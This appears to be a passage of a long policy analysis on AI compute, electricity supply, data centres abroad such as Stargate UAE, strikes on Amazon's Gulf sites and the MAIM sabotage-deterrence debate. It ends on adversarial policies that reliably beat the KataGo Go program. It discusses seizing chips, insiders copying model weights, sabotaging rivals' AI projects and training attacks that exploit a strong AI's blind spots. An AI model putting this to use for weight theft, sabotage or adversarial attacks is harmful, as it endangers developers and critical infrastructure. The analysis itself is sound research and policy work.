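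**Solar panels with batteries** are quick to manufacture but need a lot of land. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about 4 gigawatts of panels, covering around 100 square kilometres. The Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres. Horton accepts that solar could supply a 100-megawatt data centre off the grid, but thinks it fails at a gigawatt because any private network that large needs the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid. This is the best objection to Epoch AI's argument, since being willing to pay more does not by itself make transformers available. High prices should eventually lead to more transformer factories, and Hitachi Energy is investing in a new one in Mississippi.

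**Flexible demand** needs the least new equipment. Utilities build their grids for the few hottest or coldest days, so they have capacity to spare for most of the year (the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*). A Duke University study found that the existing American grid could carry many more data centres if they cut their power use at peak times (Council on Foreign Relations, *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*). They could do this by running batteries or generators, or by postponing some computing.

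According to Epoch AI, a data centre would have to cut back its power use for about 1 to 5 per cent of the time. Even if the Abilene campus shut down completely for 5 per cent of every year, it would lose no more over five years than it would from a three-month delay, which would waste $1.6 billion of its equipment's useful life. A builder would therefore gain by accepting these interruptions if they brought the grid connection forward by more than three months, and they might bring it forward by years. The main obstacle is that planners assume data centres never cut back, and regulators can change that assumption much faster than anyone can build a power line.

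The US energy secretary's advisory board found that flexibility can ease the strain on the grid, but that the country still needs new power stations, mainly gas along with solar, wind and batteries (eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*). The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that the United States needs 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity by the early 2030s. It considers this technically possible and sees regulation and institutions as the main obstacles.

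Power shortages seem likely to delay many American data centres and raise their costs, but unlikely to end the American lead before 2030. After that, the lead depends on whether manufacturers expand now.

### Power or chips?

*The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) compares America's shortage of power with China's shortage of chips. The claim about China is easy to confirm. Huawei's output for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, would need 1.2 gigawatts at the H100's efficiency. Chinese chips are less efficient, but even if they used three times as much power for the same work, the total would be under 4 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. More power stations would therefore do almost nothing for Chinese AI until the country has more chips.

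Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The American half is less clear. CSIS considers electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity, and Mytton thinks getting power on time is harder than getting chips. A rough calculation gives them some support. At 3 kilowatts each, the 5.9 million chips Nvidia makes in 2026 need about 18 gigawatts. If 78 per cent of them go to the United States, they need about 14 gigawatts there. Builders planned to open 12 gigawatts of data centres this year, and many of those sites are late.

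Chips were still scarce in November, according to Epoch AI, and the American share of new computing power has risen. If electric power were the main limit, American companies would have chips they couldn't plug in, and they would buy fewer or send them abroad. Export controls explain part of the rise in the American share, since they prevent the country with the most spare electricity from buying the chips. Companies also order chips long before they install them, so a power shortage might not affect sales for a year or more.

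The supply of chips therefore still seems to limit how much AI computing power the world adds, while electricity supply determines which American sites open on time. This could change soon, because every additional chip needs electricity and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

China's surplus electricity would become valuable for AI as soon as China could get the chips. A million H200s, about as many as the Institute for Progress thought the January export rule might allow into China, would need only about 1.4 gigawatts. China could probably connect them to power within months, while an American company might have to wait longer than that for a transformer.

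## Whether location gives control

Even where electric power is scarce, it ties AI to a territory only if developers cannot split their work among smaller sites or move it abroad, and only if the host country's government controls what a data centre produces.

### Distance from users

Nobody waits for a reply from a model in training, so a developer can train it wherever there is power. Users of a finished model rarely notice how far away it is. A signal in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 12,000 kilometres of cable, a little more than the distance from Abu Dhabi to New York, adds about 60 milliseconds each way. But if a robot has to react within 10 milliseconds, the cable to its computer can be at most 1,000 kilometres long, because the signal has to go there and back.

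In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge that this delay matters little for most uses of AI today. They expect it to matter more as driverless cars, industrial robots and live translation spread. Many countries' privacy laws also require companies to process some data within their borders. Some inference will therefore have to stay close to its users, while training can go wherever power and chips are easiest to get.

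### Splitting a training run

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate an adjustment to every weight, together called the *gradient*. To split the work, a developer puts a full copy of the model at every site and gives each site part of the batch. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and update their copies, so the copies stay identical.

In the worst case no site can start the next step until the exchange is over. The exchange takes roughly

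time = 5 µs × L + 16N / B

where L is the length of the cable loop in kilometres, N the number of weights (at 16 bits each) and B the bandwidth, the number of bits the cable carries per second.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) applies this to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, a hundred times as large as Grok 4's. The chips would sit beside 23 gas power stations along a 4,800-kilometre loop in the eastern United States, each station with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each training step would take 4.8 seconds of calculation. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond about 1.1 billion tokens, the model learns little more per step.

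The signal's travel time comes to only 24 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the size of the gradient, 1.15 million billion bits, so bandwidth matters far more than distance. Epoch AI assumes 6 million billion bits per second. The other two rows apply the same formula to slower links:

| Link | Bits per second | Exchange per step | Added to a 100-day run, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's dedicated fibre | 6 million billion | 0.22 seconds | 5 days |
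| One modern transatlantic cable | 200,000 billion | 5.8 seconds | 4 months |
| Business internet line | 10 billion | 32 hours | over 6,000 years |

Epoch AI estimates that the dedicated network would cost only $410 million, even though it would carry 30 times as much data as the transatlantic cable. The buildings and chips would cost about $240 billion.

A developer can spread a training run across a continent quite cheaply, but spreading one across an ocean would take many more cables or a method that exchanges less data. Some parts of training already exchange less. In reinforcement learning, for example, a distant site can run the model on practice problems and send back the results. Epoch AI expects this kind of work to take up much of the computing in future runs.

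Developers have already split smaller training runs. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses. In May 2025 Nvidia tested splitting the training of a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. None of these runs came near 10 gigawatts, but companies are preparing for larger ones. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites an estimate that Microsoft alone has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion for fibre between its data centres. By December 2025 Microsoft and Google were building linked sites of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

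Most developers would still rather have one big campus. Long-distance links can fail, each state has its own permits, and future training methods might need to send more data than the cables can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to split their runs mainly above 10 gigawatts, when no single site has enough power. It cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to data centres if they cut their use for 22 hours a year. Splitting a run would let a developer use that capacity wherever it is available.

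This weakens the argument from electric power, though mostly to the benefit of large countries. The United States can get around its shortage of gigawatt sites without sending anything abroad, so it has less need for a foreign country with one very large power supply.

A training run as large as Grok 4's would be hard to hide even if it were split among many small data centres, though some people worry that splitting also makes it harder for governments to see who is training a frontier model. The American rule on rented chips has a limit of about 760 H100s per data centre. If regulators counted each data centre separately, a Chinese developer could stay under the limit by renting many small ones, but a run the size of Grok 4's would need more than 200 of them, with fast links between them.

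### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the grid by putting chips on satellites, which can get sunlight almost all the time. A gigawatt would need about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, plus nearly a square kilometre of radiators, because a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, and Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. A 1-gigawatt campus on the ground holds about 330,000 chips, so orbit is not yet an alternative. Chips in orbit would also remain under government authority, because under the Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

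### Who could do what in a crisis

A data centre abroad answers to more than the host government. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, shows how power over one is divided. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42, an Emirati AI company, as the likely owner of the chips. If the Emirates and the United States fell out, the five parties would have different options:

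| Party | At Stargate UAE | Seize the chips | Switch them off | Copy the weights | Cut supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Electricity |
| Owner | G42 (probably) | Has them already | Yes | Possibly | Access to the building |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | No | Probably not | No | New chips, parts, software |
| Tenant | OpenAI | No | Only its own model | Has them already | New models |
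| State whose law binds supplier and tenant | United States | Not without force | Only through the companies | Through OpenAI | Chips and models |

The host could act fastest, because its soldiers could occupy the building within hours. G42 would be unlikely to resist, since the Emirates' national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls the company. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that many states can also use the law to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate.

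A host that seized the chips would not automatically get OpenAI's model. OpenAI can encrypt the stored weights and delete the copy held there if it acts before it loses access. But the chips need the weights in usable form while the model runs, so someone who controls the building has a better chance of extracting them than a hacker abroad. An insider could also copy them before any crisis. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which a business internet line could transfer in under half an hour.

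A seized campus would be valuable. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have computing power equal to 2 million H100s in early 2028, more than twice Huawei's total output for 2026. The host country could run open-weight models on it, or train its own if it had the researchers.

American countermeasures would work more slowly. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, so it presumably couldn't disable them from California. Lawfare notes that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centres abroad, so the US government has to act through companies that need its permission or access to the American market. It could stop Nvidia from selling chips and parts to the Emirates and order OpenAI to leave. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment supported a bill that would treat remote access to chips as an export and allow penalties against companies based abroad.

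These measures would hurt more each year, because data-centre owners replace their chips every three to six years and a copied model soon falls behind newer ones. The advantage therefore shifts from the host in the first days of a dispute to the United States over the following years. An Emirati government that wanted access to AI for decades to come would have little reason to seize the campus, unless it expected to lose American supplies anyway or had found another supplier.

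A host could also threaten an interruption to win concessions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and think that even a single-digit share of the world's compute might be enough. The comparison is weaker while the world's compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, because that growth adds 5 per cent in about two weeks. Oil producers can't replace lost supply nearly so quickly. If that growth continues, Stargate UAE would hold only about 1 per cent of the world's compute in 2028. Losing it suddenly could still badly hurt OpenAI, because other customers would already have ordered most of the new chips.

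### What the Gulf states have built

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and that commissioning was about to start. Epoch AI expects the full first gigawatt in early 2028.

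The rest may look quite different from the original plan. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now favour a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Spreading out the sites need not slow training much, since a few hundred kilometres of cable add only a millisecond or two of delay. Total power demand would remain large. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts it at up to a quarter of the country's current use.

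Saudi Arabia's big campuses are at an earlier stage. Humain, the state-backed AI company, and its partner DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A larger Humain project has only just found a contractor for its basic infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain was inviting bids for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

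The three large campuses are planned to total 12.5 gigawatts, but the buildings finished so far account for 0.2 gigawatts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wanted safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute, which is unlikely at the current pace of construction.

Much of the new capacity will serve foreign customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer at Humain's campus in Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

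### Chips in return for what?

The United States used its control of chips to bargain with the Emirates before any of this capacity existed. In return for Nvidia chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters. Epoch AI mentions a reported quota of 100,000 advanced chips a year for G42, Oracle or both. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, filling one gigawatt of capacity under that quota would take more than three years.

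In July 2026 the United States gave up part of this leverage. The Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need licences for AI chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department's reasons, in a notice Freifeld quotes, included Emirati help during the war with Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States got in return.

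Washington can require licences again, but it can't recall chips that have already arrived. The stated reasons, which did not include electricity, suggest that the Emirates won better terms through money and military cooperation.

The Emirates gain more than rent from the campus. Reuters cites Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, as saying that the finished Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the best models. G42's chief executive hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Both plans still depend on foreign companies for new chips, and for models unless G42 can build competitive ones itself.

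### Allies, the Gulf or home

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should build data centres abroad, mainly in allied democracies. Power shortages and local opposition are slowing construction at home, and some customers need data centres nearby. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. The United States, India and allies such as these together generate far more electricity than China. The researchers propose a loose coalition whose members would grant faster permits for one another's projects and do joint research on security. They also want to work with the Gulf states, but not to rely on them, because of their links to China and the danger of war.

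Speed is the weak point of this plan. By the researchers' own estimates, a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres seem to have less computing power combined than Amazon's cluster for Anthropic in Indiana. The researchers want governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than subsidise builders, which makes sense because electricity prices matter little.

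Brookings concentrates on the security risks. Foreign spies or insiders might steal weights, a host country's laws might conflict with American interests, and the United States might come to depend on foreign data centres as it now depends on Taiwan's factories. An alliance reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because even close allies have their own intelligence services and laws on access to data. Brookings accepts some foreign sites, and wants to work out which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and under what conditions.

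Keeping training at home and sending inference abroad would not be enough to protect a model's weights. A data centre that serves a model needs the same weights as the one that trained it, so a thief could take them from either. How new the model is matters more. A developer could serve a model abroad once its rivals had something nearly as good, and keep its newest one in a few well-guarded buildings. Foreign customers would then get the best models later, and some might turn to Chinese ones.

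### What a country can gain from power alone

A country with plenty of electricity but no advanced chips or leading laboratory can earn money from data centres, but competition from other sites limits how much it can charge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt American data centre at about $10 billion over twelve years, and estimate that the same one would be worth 3.5 per cent more in the Emirates, leaving aside the war. If the Emirates demanded more than about $350 million in extra taxes or fees, the company would do better in the United States.

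Delays elsewhere improve the host's position. Another year's delay in the United States would cost the company about $550 million and raise the Emirati advantage to roughly $900 million. But Finland, Canada and India would then also be more attractive than the United States, so the Emirates would have to compete with them. If a war delayed construction by six months and raised insurance and building costs, the Emirates would fall 1.7 per cent behind the United States.

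Once a company has built its data centre, it can't easily leave, so the host country can raise taxes, require local partners or insist on some computing time for its own agencies. Each demand would make the next investor more cautious. The country could also inspect the site and set rules for how the tenant uses it, which would give it some say over AI policy. As Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, none of this automatically gives the country control over the models.

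Power takes a small share of the investment, as two Saudi loans show. In November 2026, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips drawing 25 megawatts and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that rate, chips for the whole gigawatt would cost nearly $12 billion, about 30 times as much as the connections. Nexithon Technologies thinks whoever controls the connections will set the terms, but that would happen only if power became scarcer than chips worldwide.

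Unlike most countries with spare electricity, the Gulf states can also buy into the industry elsewhere. In July 2026 a group including MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, completed its purchase of the American data-centre company Aligned in a deal that valued the company at $40 billion (Rahman 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). That gives Abu Dhabi a share of the profits from data centres in the United States, which is both the host and the state whose law binds the companies.

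## Overturning a lead by sabotage or attack

A country that can't catch up in AI might try to set the leader back by sabotaging or openly attacking data centres in the leader's territory. It can't seize these, as it could a foreign company's data centres on its own soil.

### Why data centres are exposed

The equipment behind frontier AI is hard to hide and slow to replace. The Abilene campus covers 3.5 square kilometres and will give off about a gigawatt of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sites like this are too large and hot to put underground easily. The sites also depend on grid connections and on transformers that now take four or five years to arrive. Most of their chips come from a few plants in Taiwan.

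*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve armed forces to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that a hostile government could use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need.

No single site is vital to the United States, however. A one-gigawatt campus accounts for less than 5 per cent of the roughly 22 gigawatts that American AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Its loss would hurt the company that rents it far more than it would hurt the country.

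### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The best-documented attacks on commercial data centres came in March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. Drones hit two sites of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close by damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that all three went offline, which interrupted banking and payments. Later that month, Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) described a second disruption in Bahrain.

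Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

Six months later, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline. AWS announced in September that it could not recover any data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of data centres that back one another up. It was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that backups within one region are not enough if an enemy destroys several sites there.

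The strikes had no visible effect on frontier AI. Anthropic, which uses Amazon's data centres, announced Mythos Preview about five weeks later. Amazon still planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, and shortly before the September announcement it unveiled another $6 billion campus in Louisiana. But this is weak evidence of what would happen if an enemy hit a large training campus, because the damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services. Iran also carried out the strikes as part of a war, rather than to catch up in AI.

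### Delay or reversal

A strike can destroy chips and buildings, but a model's weights are a file that the developer can copy to many places. The researchers' knowledge would also survive, unless the attack killed many of them. The leader would be unable to run and improve its models for a time, but it would not have to invent them again.

How long it would take to recover depends partly on chip production. Suppose American capacity grows at the world's rate of 3.3-fold a year, an attack destroys a share f of it, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. The country regains its old level after t years, where

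3.3^t = 1 + f

If the United States starts with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China with 10, this gives:

| American compute destroyed | Advantage over China just after the attack | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.5 times | 1 month |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 times | 4 months |
| 86 per cent | None | 6 months |
| All of it | China ahead | 7 months |

China would have to destroy 86 per cent of American compute to draw level, and would then fall behind again as new chips arrived. The loss would also matter less each month. A year after losing half of its compute, the United States would have 2.8 times as much as before the attack, compared with 3.3 times without the attack.

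These best cases assume that the new chips would go into sites companies were already building, so recovery would not have to wait for the ruined sites to be rebuilt. If the attack also destroyed the unfinished sites or the transformers meant for them, the delay could last years.

Cutting off the supply of chips would do more lasting harm. But even if Taiwan shipped nothing for three years and China also destroyed half of American compute at the start, the United States would still have more than twice as much compute as China at the end.

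Delaying the leader may be enough for a follower whose models are close behind. In the simpler version of Gan's model, where a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up, halting the leader for six months would let the follower close about two-thirds of the gap. But the leader would probably strike back, and a follower that lost its own data centres would gain much less.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

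The best-known proposal to use sabotage as a deterrent is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect any great power to threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn a lead into dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

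Under MAIM, a country deters a bid for dominance by threatening to make it fail, whereas a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. The main trigger for acting on the MAIM threat would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. Rivals would fear both that the leader would win and that it might lose control of its AI.

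A country would begin with covert sabotage or hacking and move to physical attacks only if these failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. They present MAIM as both a prediction of how states will behave and a policy that would make their behaviour safer.

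The proposal works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance in time, disable it, and avoid starting a general war in the process. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control, doubts that a foreign government could tell when a rival's AI progress warranted an attack. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and spies know less. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger, because a nuclear attack is obvious.

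Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid by hacking. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory can hand over its research to AI with no visible change. OpenAI's agents already do about three workdays of work for every workday its researchers put in, and no particular higher ratio is an obvious point at which to attack.

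Inspections would make the trigger easier to detect. MIRI thinks this is circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries could start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That could work for a large, slow project, but less well for a quick one.

MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion might be too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. But Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI improves slowly enough, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM therefore depends on progress being fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to act.

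### Disabling it

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Sabotage would be less conspicuous, but MIRI expects it only to slow a project. If a training run is sabotaged, the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI companies' equipment is more varied and has many different owners. MIRI's essay also reports that in a small sample of war games about advanced AI, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

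Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined leader. The leader would have to divert money and time from research to protection, and protecting its sites heavily while refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. Delaney adds that a rival could claim to have planted hidden faults in the leader's model. The leader might then be afraid to use the model in weapons, even if the claim was false.

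Burying a gigawatt campus to protect it would be difficult, although the Emirates are considering underground sites after the Iranian strikes. Spreading the chips across many sites is easier. In Epoch AI's design for a training run along a 4,800-kilometre loop, the fibre network adds less than 0.2 per cent to the cost of the buildings and chips. Finding power and permits for so many sites would be the harder part.

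Scattering also makes theft easier, because the leader has more buildings to guard. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that if a country gathers its AI research in one secure place to keep out spies, a single military attack would do more damage.

Mazarr wants countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to scatter and protect their own so that an attack would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. A leader has reason to prefer protecting its projects to MAIM, under which it would leave its lead open to sabotage. If leaders follow their own interests, the second premise will weaken over time.

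### Avoiding a general war

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each would find it hard to ignore a strike on its territory. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant to slow AI research could do much wider damage and look like the start of a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leader would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone further than its rivals would accept. Delaney notes that starting with small attacks could also leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they understand what is at stake. They compare sabotage of AI projects to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weak on the main point, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

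In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. Mazarr notes that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the temptation to attack, and that agreed rules would reduce that temptation. The temptation would exist without their proposal, but a government that had already announced plans for sabotage might find it harder to hold back when the evidence was unclear.

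Deterrence could also help the leader. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

Delaney puts numbers on the disagreement, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and shifting all three down or up by ten percentage points would change the result to 15 or 39 per cent.

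### When rivals believe that the lead is decisive

People who want their country to race for superintelligence usually argue that the winner would have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival who believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the race ended. If AI could destroy a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, that country might prefer to risk a limited war now.

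According to Amadori and colleagues, some advocates of racing say the winner could use its advantage to shut down every other country's AI programme by force, which gives rivals further cause for alarm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government that feared for its country's survival might risk even nuclear war to prevent such a shutdown.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a leader to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no one to race against. The leader might hide its progress, but the energy, chips and researchers needed for such a large project would give it away. Or the rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race and leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. On this argument, a larger lead is more likely to provoke an attack.

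How governments would behave depends on what they believe, and at present few seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which wide use matters as much as the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change a government's mind. Clark (2025), summarizing a RAND paper on preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, observes that people who advise governments could make war more likely by explaining how powerful AI might become.

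An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses "preemption" in a different sense, to mean releasing an unsafe system before a rival can release its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this choice formally. In a simplified version, an unsafe system has a chance q of causing a catastrophe that does D of harm to every country, and otherwise brings its owner a prize V. A country that releases first can expect (1 − q)V − qD. If it waits and its rival releases the same kind of system, it gets no prize and can expect −qD. The expected harm qD is the same in both cases, so neither country has a reason to wait, however large D is.

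The result depends on the assumption that the rival will release its system anyway. Katzke and Futerman think each country would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In that case, waiting avoids the catastrophe, D no longer cancels out, and inspections become valuable to both sides.

Fear of a decisive lead therefore makes the lead more dangerous without necessarily shortening it. An attack on American data centres this year would probably delay the United States by some months and expose China's much smaller stock of chips to retaliation. A delay of months would matter much more just before an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's example, only six months separate the two projects, so a six-month delay at that point would let the follower catch up before the leader pulled away. The threat alone might also shorten the lead, if the leader slowed down to avoid provoking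 an attack.

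## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A weaker side could set a leader back without sabotaging its equipment if it could steer the leader's AI into situations where it reliably fails. The best evidence that a very strong system can have such a weakness comes from the board game Go.

To show that a Go program has a blind spot, someone has to cause the same kind of failure repeatedly in a program that still beats strong players in ordinary games. A single loss isn't enough, because any program can lose through bad luck or an ordinary error, and an opponent who can't tell when the next error will come can't exploit it. The program also has to be strong otherwise, because a generally weak program loses to every good player. The evidence is clearest when whoever causes the failures plays badly against everyone else.

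### How KataGo chooses a move

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player who fills all the empty points next to an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each pass through the tree is called a visit and usually adds one new position. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest value of

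V + α · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, V is KataGo's average estimated chance of winning in the positions explored after it, n is the number of those positions, N is the total number explored after all possible moves, and α is a constant. The first part favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has explored little. When KataGo has used all its visits, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

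The search therefore depends heavily on the network. Among moves that look equally good, it divides its visits roughly in proportion to p, the probability the network gives each move, so a move with a probability of one in a thousand gets about one visit in a thousand. Unless the search reaches the end of the game, it also relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. If the network's output for a position is badly wrong, a modest amount of search may not correct it.

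This works extremely well in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the 2022 version of KataGo, with 512 visits a move, was more than 600 rating points above the best human player, enough to win about 97 games in 100.

KataGo reached this level by playing about 57 million games against itself. The training adjusted the network to better predict which moves the search would choose and who would win each game. But both players in these games share the same misjudgements. If neither steers towards a position they misjudge, it rarely comes up and the error stays. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and real training covers a tiny fraction of them.

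### Training an opponent for one target

Wang and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a strategy meant to make one particular system fail rather than to play well in general. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as can anyone who downloads the program, but they did not use its weights directly. Their program, the adversary, trained against fixed versions of KataGo and could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

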